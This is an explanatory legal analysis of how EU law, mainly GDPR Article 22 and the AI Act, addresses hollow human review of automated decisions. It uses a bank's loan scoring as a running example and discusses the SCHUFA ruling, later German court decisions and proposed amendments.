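# Legal competence requirements for human overseers of automated decisions

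## What is a hollow human review, and which laws address it?

In a hollow human review, a person formally approves each case but does not assess it, or could not change the outcome. Several laws limit how far an organisation may leave decisions about people to software, usually by requiring the involvement of a human who can understand the system, judge its output and change the result. In the European Union, this requirement comes chiefly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act, which governs how organisations build, sell and use AI systems. Hollow reviews are a practical difficulty for both laws because it is much cheaper to assign a reviewer than to give that person the means to disagree with the system.

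At a bank that uses software to assess consumer loan applications, a loan officer opens an application and sees a credit score, a recommended refusal and a button marked "approve". Pressing the button accepts the recommendation, so the bank refuses the loan. The bank's log records the officer's name and the outcome, but not whether the officer studied the file.

### What a real review takes

For the review to be real, the officer has to understand the system, have the relevant information and enough time, hold the authority to depart from the recommendation, and be willing to use that authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a similar list in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Four of the conditions come from the researchers Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the information needed to evaluate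 the output, agency, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks to the people concerned. The EDPS adds that the organisation has to provide sufficient time.

The officer needs to know what the score measures and where it tends to go wrong, but does not need to reconstruct the model's calculations. For example, someone who moved to the country last year may score badly without ever missing a payment, because the credit agency holds few records on them. An officer who does not know that having few records can lower a score will take a low score to mean that the applicant is unreliable. The EDPS describes a similar gap in understanding in the Basque Country, where police officers and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. They reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its output and in some instances followed it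 without critical evaluation.

A lack of information or time is less visible. If the officer cannot open the database that holds the payslips and the applicant's explanation of an old default, training does not help, because the officer has nothing to compare with the score. If the bank expects 160 files in an eight-hour day, each file gets three minutes. How much time is enough depends on the task. The EDPS points out that checking that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. Deciding whether someone can repay a loan also requires judgement, and three minutes is not much time for that.

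Human overseers can lack authority formally or only in practice. When Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's public employment service were formally allowed to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, but heavy workloads, insufficient training and unclear guidance made this difficult. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

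A reviewer may also have the power to stop a wrong decision but not want to use it. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) matched tax records against welfare claims to recover supposed overpayments. According to the EDPS, staff had the understanding and, in theory, the power to stop a wrong debt notice, but management's targets rewarded the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. The loan officer faces a milder version of the same pressure. If the officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the bank can trace the loan to the officer, but it will probably never find out about a wrong refusal the officer confirmed, since the applicant never gets the chance to repay.

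Competence in the narrow sense covers only the first of these conditions. A fully trained officer with three minutes per file and a hostile manager will still produce hollow reviews, so a law that regulates only who the reviewer is may not secure real review.

### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision is an outcome that a system produces and that takes effect without a person deciding. Decision support is output, such as a score or a recommendation, that a person considers before deciding. The loan officer's software is formally decision support. The GDPR's central term, "solely automated decision", is narrower and means a decision made without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when someone with the authority and competence to change the decision assesses the case and considers the relevant information. Under this definition, a decision that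 a person signs after a hollow review is still solely automated.

Organisations have often defended their tools as decision support. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three levels of risk, with nationality as one factor. Two civil society organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory. The Home Office answered that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", then withdrew it in August 2020, before the case reached a hearing. Officials did make the decisions, but the risk level had already determined how closely they would examine each applicant. A check on the final step alone would have missed that.

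Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking even when other evidence contradicts it, blurs the line further. Frequent agreement with a system does not by itself prove this bias. Police officers in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool that graded suspects' risk of reoffending, but unbiased officers would have done the same if the tool was usually right. Cases where researchers know the output is wrong provide better evidence. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to presume that the system is deciding and arrange oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as practical guidance, not as legal interpretation.

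Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Under the AI Act, it is the deployer, because it uses an AI system under its own authority. The provider is the organisation that builds the scoring system, or has it built, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Software that scores people's creditworthiness is a high-risk system, subject to the AI Act's strictest duties short of prohibition. An overseer is the person an organisation assigns to monitor such a system or review its outputs. "Reviewer" is the more exact word for someone who works case by case, as the loan officer does.

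### A ban and a duty

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of a credit application. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Palmiotto traces the ban to a fear that full automation would damage human dignity and let decision-makers abdicate responsibility.

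Under this design, the law applies only when no human is involved. If the loan officer's review is real, the ban does not apply and the bank needs no exception. Much therefore depends on the word "solely", and the bank has a reason to have somebody sign off on its automated decisions. Regulators have long refused to count a token gesture as involvement, but it is harder to say how much more the law requires.

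The AI Act imposes a positive duty instead. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties depend on the kind of system and its purpose, so they apply to the bank even if its officers make the final decision. The drawback is that somebody has to establish what "effectively" means, and a regulator cannot do that by checking whether a human was present.

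Both laws apply at once, since the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules on personal data intact. Suppose the bank dismissed its loan officers and let the system refuse applicants directly, while a skilled team monitored the results and could halt the system. The bank might well satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules, but it would still need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. If careful loan officers decided every application instead, the Article 22 ban would not apply, but the bank would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements for its scoring system.

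### Deciding a case and supervising a process

The two designs give the human different jobs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes these jobs by their causal role, meaning what happens if the human does nothing. If no decision can issue without the human, the human is a gate, commonly called a "human in the loop". If decisions issue by default and the human can stop or change them, the human is a switch, or a "human on the loop". The two can look almost identical on the screen. An officer is a gate if the software sends a refusal only once the officer approves it, and a switch if the software sends it at midnight unless the officer objects.

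A mandatory signature means that no refusal takes effect without the loan officer, but it does not make the officer an overseer. For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and who is in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. An officer who approves 160 refusals a day without reading them does not reduce any risk, because the officer would have approved a wrong refusal too.

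By contrast, a credit-risk manager at the same bank might read about fifty files a month out of several thousand. The manager compares refusal rates across age groups and districts, knows that the score works badly for applicants with short credit histories, and can suspend the model. This person may oversee the system well despite reading so few files. Even a month of oversight without any intervention has some value, provided that the manager would have intervened if there had been a serious fault.

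Supervision of this kind often cannot help someone who has already been refused. Baum and Laux distinguish real-time monitoring, periodic review after the event, and limits that a human sets in advance, such as a rule that the system may not refuse anyone with less than two years of credit records. Only real-time monitoring can change a decision in progress. Checking a batch of refusals before the letters go out counts as real-time monitoring, since nothing has yet taken effect. A monthly audit improves the system for later applicants but leaves last month's refusals in place unless the bank reopens them.

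The same person can hold both jobs, and at a small lender probably will. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this, because a person whose action the process requires is part of that process and may not be detached enough to criticise it. They suggest adding a second, independent overseer at a higher level, or an interface that shows the officer where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

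They conclude that well-run supervision under Article 14 may protect people better than the human presence in each decision that the wording of Article 22 appears to require. The argument is persuasive about hollow reviews, because a hollow review still has a human present. But the argument is conceptual. They do not present it as an explanation of the AI Act's own terms, and they concede that there is no settled measure of how much risk reduction is enough. Even good supervision of decisions in aggregate also does not satisfy an applicant who wants someone to look at their own file.

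### From 1995 to 2026

An earlier version of the ban, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU closely modelled Article 22 of the GDPR on that provision. The GDPR was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Critics, including Palmiotto, objected that a rule about solely automated decisions misses most real systems, which assist officials and employees without replacing them. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU narrowed that gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

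The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Its rules for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, made the change, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. High-risk systems already in use before the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A bank that installs its scoring software before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design could therefore stay outside the oversight duties for years.

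The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied, the Article 4 duty on AI literacy, which means staff's general knowledge of AI. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of it. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". In December 2026, the AI Act requires the loan officer's bank to take some steps to educate the officer about AI, but does not yet require it to give the officer the competence or the authority to oversee the scoring system.

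For now, the officer's review matters mainly under the GDPR, and that text may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate package of amendments. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, the package would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reported the next day that talks on a final text could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position.

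## When does human involvement take a decision outside the GDPR's ban?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers a bank's refusal of a loan only if the refusal is a decision about the applicant, is based solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects. A loan officer's involvement is relevant to whether the refusal meets the second condition, but the GDPR does not define "solely".

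### What the Article covers

Article 22 is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, but regulators read it as a prohibition, which binds the bank whether or not anyone objects. If applicants merely had a right to object, the bank could refuse thousands of people automatically and deal only with the few who complained.

The GDPR does not define "decision" either. In the bank's case, the decision is most obviously the refusal, but a credit agency's score may have made that refusal almost inevitable. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

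A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, such as when an authority denies a housing benefit or a border agency refuses entry. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. Regulators look at whether a decision could seriously affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the impact lasts, and whether it could lead to exclusion or discrimination. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Targeted advertising usually has no such effect, but it may if a lender repeatedly shows ads for high-interest loans to someone it knows is in financial difficulty.

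### The three exceptions

If a refusal meets all these conditions, the bank must rely on a contract, a law or the applicant's explicit consent. It cannot rely on its "legitimate interests", a flexible ground that organisations use for much other processing of personal data. The bank may use especially sensitive data, such as health records, in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and it must add suitable safeguards.

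Lenders may find the contract exception harder to use than it looks, because regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly. Saving money or time is not enough if a less intrusive method would work as well. Regulators suggest that an employer might qualify if it receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without automated screening. A bank whose loan officers already handle every file would have some trouble arguing that people cannot do the work. It could reply that its officers keep up only because they barely read the files, but it would then be admitting that they do not meaningfully review them.

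Consent is also difficult to rely on, because the bank must be able to show that applicants understood what they were agreeing to. Authorisation by law depends on the legislature. Recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as possible subjects for such a law, which must also set out suitable measures to protect the people affected.

### Before the decision and after it

Human involvement has different legal effects before and after a decision. If a loan officer really assesses an application before the bank refuses it, the refusal falls outside Article 22. The human intervention guaranteed by Article 22(3) comes only after the software has refused the applicant under the contract or consent exception. That intervention may reverse the refusal, but it does not make the original refusal a human decision, so the bank still needed the exception when the software refused.

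An officer who works before the decision sees every file, including those of people who would never think of complaining. A reviewer who comes in afterwards under Article 22(3) sees only the applicants who ask, probably the more confident or better informed ones. But these applicants can add information that the software never had. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law firm's summary of regulators' draft guidance, lists this information among the data that the reviewer should thoroughly assess. The applicant who moved to the country last year could send bank statements from abroad and explain why the credit agency holds so little on them.

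Applicants who receive only a token human review may end up with less protection than applicants whose refusals are openly automated. A bank that openly automates its refusals must tell applicants so, give them meaningful information about the logic involved and, under the contract or consent exception, provide human intervention on request. If the bank instead treats an officer's click as a human decision, it will offer none of this under Article 22. When the officer never read the file, the refusal still needs an exception to be lawful, but the applicant would have to discover this before they could object.

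### The regulators' test

The demand that the human be competent comes from guidelines by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Working Party published a draft of the guidelines, known as WP251, in October 2017 and the final version in February 2018. The EDPB endorsed them when it took over in May 2018. Article 22 itself does not describe the human whose involvement counts. Even the safeguard in its third paragraph requires only "human intervention on the part of the controller", and does not mention skill, training or authority.

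Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be meaningful and more than "a token gesture". The overseer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision", and should consider all the relevant data. The Working Party's example of involvement that does not count is someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Involvement does count when a person reviews what is in effect an automated recommendation and takes other factors into account before making the final decision.

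An officer lacks "authority" if a manager automatically reverses their overrides. "Competence" is less clear, because lawyers also use the word for a legal power, and in that sense it would add nothing to "authority". It is better read as ability. Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* reports that the Working Party asked for "authority and capability" for the review that an applicant can demand after a decision, and there is no obvious reason why a human involved before the decision should need a different quality. But the passage on competence sets no level of training or minimum time per file.

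The duty to consider all the relevant data may be the most demanding part. An officer cannot fulfil it without access to the applicant's file and time to read it. The officer also needs the competence to recognise which data are relevant.

Guidelines of this kind do not bind courts, and the competence requirement rests on the regulators' interpretation of one adverb, so it is more open to challenge than a requirement that legislators had written into the Article. A bank could argue that "solely" ordinarily means "only", and that any human step therefore takes a decision outside the Article. It could also cite recital 71, which refers to recruitment "without any human intervention". The argument is weak, because it would let an organisation avoid the ban by hiring someone to press a button, and the ban would then protect hardly anyone.

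Under the guidelines, a controller should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, the written analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. A regulator can use this record as a starting point. But the bank writes it in advance, based on how the process is meant to work, so it can describe a careful review that no officer has time to perform.

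### What the reviewer could do, or what the reviewer did

The Working Party's test covers both a reviewer's capacity (authority and competence) and their conduct (considering the data and influencing the result). Suppose that a well-trained loan officer has full power to override the software and plenty of time, but approves the software's refusal of a loan without opening the file. This is a human decision if capacity is enough, but a solely automated one if conduct also matters.

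Scholars have given different reasons for wanting a human in the process, and these reasons support different answers. Ben Wagner's 2019 article *Liable, but Not in Control?* introduced the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people do little more than rubber-stamp decisions. Wagner argued that rules for purely automated decisions do not cover such systems, and proposed criteria for meaningful human agency, including whether people have enough time and suitable qualifications. An inspector could check most of these criteria without watching anyone decide a case, so they fit a test of capacity fairly well.

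In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), Reuben Binns defended human judgement as a way of securing individual justice, which means assessing each person's case on its own merits. An unused power to override does nothing for individual justice. If Article 22 protects individual justice, the officer must actually have looked at the applicant's circumstances, and it is too lenient to test only whether the officer could have overridden the decision.

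In 2023, Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul de Hert treated human involvement as a safeguard against organisations abdicating responsibility for their systems. Their concern could support either test, because a bank takes responsibility by giving its officers the means to disagree with the software, but abdicates some of it if it never checks whether they use those means.

The practical case for a capacity test is that it gives a stable answer. The bank can check before it lends to anyone whether its officers have the training, access and permissions they need, and a regulator can check the same things. Under a conduct test, the answer can change from one file to the next. If an officer reads one application closely and barely looks at another, the bank makes one lawful human decision and one solely automated decision that may be unlawful. The applicants could not tell which they had received, and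 the bank might not know either.

The wording of the Article nevertheless supports a test of what the reviewer actually did. It concerns "a decision" and what that decision is based on, and competence that the officer never used was no part of the basis for refusing this applicant. A test of capacity alone would also accept most of the hollow reviews that the guidelines are meant to exclude, because many of the people who conduct them are able to do better. The more convincing reading therefore requires both capacity and conduct. A reviewer needs authority and competence to be meaningfully involved, and must also use them. Proof of training and authority is then evidence that real review was possible, but the controller would need further evidence that it took place.

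An officer can pass a conduct test without disagreeing with the software. If "actual influence on the result" were read to mean that reviewers must change some outcomes, nobody could meaningfully review a system that was always right. It makes more sense to ask whether the officer would have changed this refusal if the file had given good reason to, although the bank's log cannot show this.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

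None of the proposed changes to Article 22 would settle this dispute, because they would keep the word "solely" without defining it. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, would have replaced the Article's first two paragraphs, and the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the wording. Instead of giving people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, the new text would permit such decisions "only where" one of the three exceptions applies.

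The new opening changes little logically, because a decision permitted only under certain conditions is forbidden without them. It could still matter in court, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read conditions for a permission more broadly. The accompanying recital treated the rule as a permission, presenting the change as a clarification that these decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met".

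The Commission made a more concrete change to the contract exception. An automated decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". According to the recital, the fact that a human could also make the decision would not stop the controller from automating it. The controller would only have to choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated options, so the bank would no longer have to explain why its loan officers could not do the work.

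The proposal did not change the safeguards in the third paragraph, so a refused applicant could still have demanded human intervention. But human review would probably have moved from before the decision to after it, and taken place only when the person affected asked for it. A bank that could openly automate its decisions would also have had less use for a nominal reviewer. That might have reduced the number of nominal reviews, but only because fewer cases would have been subject to review.

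The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopted a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked legislators to clarify the changes to automated decision-making to make them "meaningful and legally sound". According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026), they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, as the Court of Justice had clarified it, and to state it and its exceptions clearly. They objected more strongly to the Commission's new definition of personal data, which they urged legislators not to adopt.

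The governments went further than the regulators had asked. According to EDRi, ten days after the opinion the Council's presidency, which chairs the governments' negotiations, circulated a draft that removed both the amendment to Article 22 and its recital. EDRi welcomed the deletion and warned that the Commission's version could have made automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings.

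Agreement on the rest of the package took another eight months. By mid-June the presidency had presented five compromise texts, and a draft negotiating mandate of 22 June contained amendments to fourteen articles of the GDPR, according to the cover note to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The item was then taken off the agenda because Germany and seven other member states wanted more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from the industry association AAVIT. The governments' ambassadors considered a new compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it, and they agreed a revised text two weeks later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

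It is less certain how the final mandate deals with Article 22. White describes the mandate's position on the definition of personal data, biometric verification and the training of AI models, but does not mention automated decisions. This is consistent with the governments having kept the February deletion, but it is weak evidence because White's article is a news report on a 179-page text.

The European Parliament could also bring the amendment back. Rijo reports that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), which cites the German news site netzpolitik.org, Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. In March 2026, national leaders called for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of the year. This package will miss that deadline if the February date is right. As of December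 2026, Article 22 still applies in its original wording.

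## What did the SCHUFA ruling decide?

The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted Article 22 for the first time in Case C-634/21, on 7 December 2023. The CJEU (2023) held that a credit agency itself makes a solely automated decision when it calculates a person's score, if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with them. This can apply even when an employee of the lender signs the refusal.

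### A loan of €5,000

In July 2018 a woman whom the judgment calls OQ applied to the German lender TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. The credit agency SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, and the bank turned her down. A SCHUFA score forecasts how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan. The company produces it by assigning the person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, OQ's score counted as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA's database held no negative payment entries for her.

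OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to list the factors behind the score or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

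In October 2021 the Wiesbaden court paused the case and put two questions to the CJEU. It first asked whether calculating a score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. If not, it asked whether the GDPR prevents Germany from setting its own conditions for the use of scores. The CJEU answered yes to the first question, so it did not need to answer the second.

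### How the Court reasoned

The CJEU held that the result of a calculation can be a "decision", rejecting SCHUFA's argument that it had made none. The court reasoned that recital 71 uses the word broadly enough to cover "a measure" that significantly affects someone.

The Court only briefly discussed whether the decision was solely automated. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA profiled people automatically, and the Court found that sufficient. On this question, it did not consider what the bank's employees did with the score afterwards.

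The bank's conduct became relevant only when the CJEU asked whether the score significantly affected OQ. The Wiesbaden court had found that if a consumer's score was too low, the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU accepted this finding without examining how TeamBank handled its files, and concluded that the score played a "determining role" in the granting of credit. It relied partly on the wording of the Wiesbaden court's question. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a survey of the German case law, also observes that the Wiesbaden court had framed its question in terms suggesting that the score was decisive.

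The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation of the logic behind the score, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might owe her an explanation but could not give it, because a lender "generally does not have" that information. An agency and a lender could thus avoid Article 22 by having the agency calculate the score and the lender refuse the loan.

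The CJEU confirmed the regulators' view that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects. The ban therefore also protects applicants who wrongly believe that someone read their file.

### What the ruling does to hollow review

The CJEU looked at how closely the outcome followed the score. It did not ask whether TeamBank's employees understood the score, were allowed to depart from it or had time to read applications. The regulators' guidelines, by contrast, start with the human's authority and competence.

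Under the Court's approach, if low scores almost always lead to refusals, a credit agency cannot escape Article 22 by pointing to the loan officer who signs the refusals. An applicant does not have to prove that the officer was badly trained or rushed, which would be nearly impossible from outside the bank. But the approach gives the bank no guidance on what a competent officer would need to know or do.

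The Court reasoned that lenders generally do not have the information needed to explain a score, which means their loan officers do not have it either. An officer who sees only "85.96%" cannot tell whether the applicant has missed payments or has a short credit history. Training can teach the officer that both are possible, but not which one applies to this applicant. The officer can still compare the score with payslips and bank statements, and may reasonably depart from it, but cannot check how the agency arrived at it.

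Suppose the loan officer's decisions agree with the score in 98% of cases. As with the police officers in Durham, frequent agreement alone does not show undue reliance. It may not even show that low scores lead to refusal in almost all cases. For example, if the software recommends 900 approvals and 100 refusals, and the officer accepts every approval but overturns 20 of the refusals, the overall agreement is 98%, but one in five applicants with a low score still gets the loan.

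If the officer instead refuses 98 of the 100 applicants with low scores, the case looks much more like OQ's, but the scores may not have caused the refusals. German was the language of the case, and under the German text of the ruling, the test is whether the contract depends decisively ("maßgeblich abhängt") on the score. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) quotes this text. An officer who would have refused the same 98 people after reading their files without the scores does not depend decisively on them. One could test this by giving the officer some of the files again with the scores removed or altered. The CJEU did not require such evidence and inferred the score's role from how often refusals followed low scores.

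An accurate score can still meet this test, because a lender may have good reasons to draw strongly on it. An officer might read every file attentively, know the score's weaknesses and still give it most of the weight because it predicts defaults better than the officer can. Under the regulators' guidelines, that officer's involvement would probably count as meaningful, so the bank's refusal would be a human decision. The agency's score could still be a solely automated decision. These conclusions are compatible, since they concern two acts by two controllers, but they show that the CJEU's test covers heavy reliance on a score whether the human review is real or a formality.

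### The missing threshold

The CJEU did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the ruling to apply. The German think tank cep objected in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring* that the ruling leaves open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone can prove it. The phrase "in almost all cases" describes the facts that the Wiesbaden court reported, so lenders can infer that near-total reliance is enough, but not whether 80% or 60% would be.

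In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot raised the further problem that the same score can be a decision when one lender applies it as a cut-off but not when another treats it as one consideration among several. The agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how its customers will use the score. Employers and insurers sometimes use credit scores too, which makes the use even harder to predict.

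Genicot suggested treating every credit agency's score as a decision. The proposal follows the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone later uses the scores. This would give agencies certainty, and applicants would not have to argue about the bank's internal process. But the proposal is difficult to reconcile with the judgment, because the CJEU tied its answer to the lender's reliance on the score. LG Bayreuth also treated reliance as a condition, remarking that an agency may calculate as many scores as it likes until it sends one to a customer whose decision the score significantly affects.

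Leaving the threshold vague also has some merit. If the limit were 95%, a lender could meet it by overturning a few refusals at random, and the remaining applicants would be no better off. But vagueness does not solve the problem of proof, which German courts have had to deal with since 2023.

### Proving reliance in the German courts

In the Bayreuth case, a woman applied to several banks, mostly for consumer loans of €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them refused her. She sued the credit agency, which argued that she had to prove, for each refusal, that its score had been decisive. The agency also pointed out that its contracts forbade customers to process the score automatically. If its customers obeyed that clause, a human must have been involved in every refusal.

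In April 2025 the court ruled largely against the agency on this point. It presumed that businesses which pay for a score draw strongly on it, and left it to the agency to rebut that presumption. It also thought it would be highly unusual for anyone in largely automated mass business to re-examine a refusal individually after a bad score. It accepted that lenders might treat the score as one criterion among several for a much larger loan. The woman still had to show that each bank had refused her a specific contract, which she did by going through the list of enquiries with the judges. The court awarded her €3,000 in damages.

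The presumption is a sensible response to nominal human review because it puts the burden of proof on the party that can find out more. The agency had contracts with the banks and could have asked them how they decided. Its clause against automatic processing committed the banks to human involvement, but the agency offered no evidence that any bank had complied.

Other courts disagreed about how much reliance on a score is necessary. PayTechLaw reports that in March 2025 the Bamberg Regional Court found the score clearly decisive, while acknowledging that it need not be the only reason for a refusal. In June the Nuremberg Higher Regional Court was stricter, holding in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a mere possibility or abstract risk of influence does not meet the CJEU's test.

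The Bamberg Higher Regional Court went further in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), stating that a person can demand scores that are not purely automated only if the automated decision takes direct legal effect without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. The effect of this condition depends on what "own responsibility" means. If a bank acts on its own responsibility whenever its employee formally makes the decision, a token review would be enough to keep the agency outside Article 22, and the gap that the CJEU wanted to close would reopen. If the phrase requires the employee to assess the application independently, the Bamberg court's position is much closer to the regulators' test.

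OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled in her favour in late 2025. TeamBank had told the data protection authority that it requested SCHUFA's score for every application, but that the score was only one of many factors, including income and existing debts. According to PPC Land, the court found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient whether or not other factors also played a part. The bank used a score tailored to this type of loan because SCHUFA's standard scores did not predict defaults well enough, and the court reasoned that such a score must carry substantial weight.

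That inference is plausible for the bank's policy but weaker for any individual refusal. A bespoke score may be influential in general and still make no difference to the outcome for an applicant whose debts exceed their income. The court's answer therefore makes the "one factor among several" defence harder to use, but does not settle when that defence would succeed.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, addressed the problem of proving that a score led to a refusal. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls its solution a "lightning and thunder rule". If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows closely, the courts presume that the score triggered the refusal, so the applicant no longer needs the bank's internal documents. This is a narrower starting point than that of the Bayreuth court, which relied on the fact that customers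 paid for the score.

To rebut the presumption, SCHUFA would probably have to show how the bank reached its decision. A log with only the officer's name and the outcome would be weak evidence. Notes on what the officer read, or on why the applicant's other documents did not outweigh the score, would be more convincing. The presumption does not itself require the bank to keep such notes, because the applicant's claim is against SCHUFA.

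### The bank's position and German law

The CJEU did not decide whether TeamBank's refusal was also a solely automated decision. It mentioned the possibility only in passing, when explaining why a right to information against the bank would not help. A bank that almost always follows low scores therefore cannot assume that the ban applies only to the agency. Its own refusal still falls under Article 22 if its officers are not meaningfully involved. The Court also did not say whether its reasoning would apply to a score that the bank calculates itself. The bank would then both calculate the score and refuse the loan, so the argument about a gap between two companies would not apply, and the question would again be what the officer did.

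It matters to the applicant which company made the automated decision. If it was SCHUFA, any human intervention the applicant can demand under Article 22(3) comes from SCHUFA, whose employee might correct the score but cannot grant the loan. The applicant would then have to return to the bank and hope it would reconsider. The regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) found that the agency had not provided for any human intervention in its scoring, although people could challenge individual pieces of data.

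SCHUFA also needed an exception from the ban. It could hardly rely on a contract with the applicants, since it normally has none. The main alternative was section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which set conditions for scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that section 31 was sufficient, because it regulated only the use of scores, not their calculation. The CJEU left the question to that court, but warned that SCHUFA would automatically breach Article 22 without a valid legal basis. The Bayreuth judges later concluded that section 31 did not provide a valid legal basis.

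Article 22(3) expressly grants safeguards such as human intervention on request only under the contract and consent exceptions, but the CJEU also held that a national law authorising solely automated decisions must include them. A legislature can therefore allow automatic scoring without human involvement in each case, but it must let people obtain human intervention afterwards.

Germany took more than two years to replace section 31. A first attempt lapsed when the previous parliament ended. The law firm Heuking (2026) described the government's plans for a new section 37a as a response to the SCHUFA ruling. The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected above all to a draft's blanket ban on using address and account data, which it said would endanger established fraud prevention methods. Parliament passed the reform on 17 April 2026 as part of a law on consumer credit, according to Noerr's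 *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). The text from the Bundestag (2026) deletes section 31 and inserts section 37a, titled "Scoring". The new section was due to take effect on 20 November 2026, so all the German rulings described earlier concern the older law.

### Does a right to an explanation expose hollow review?

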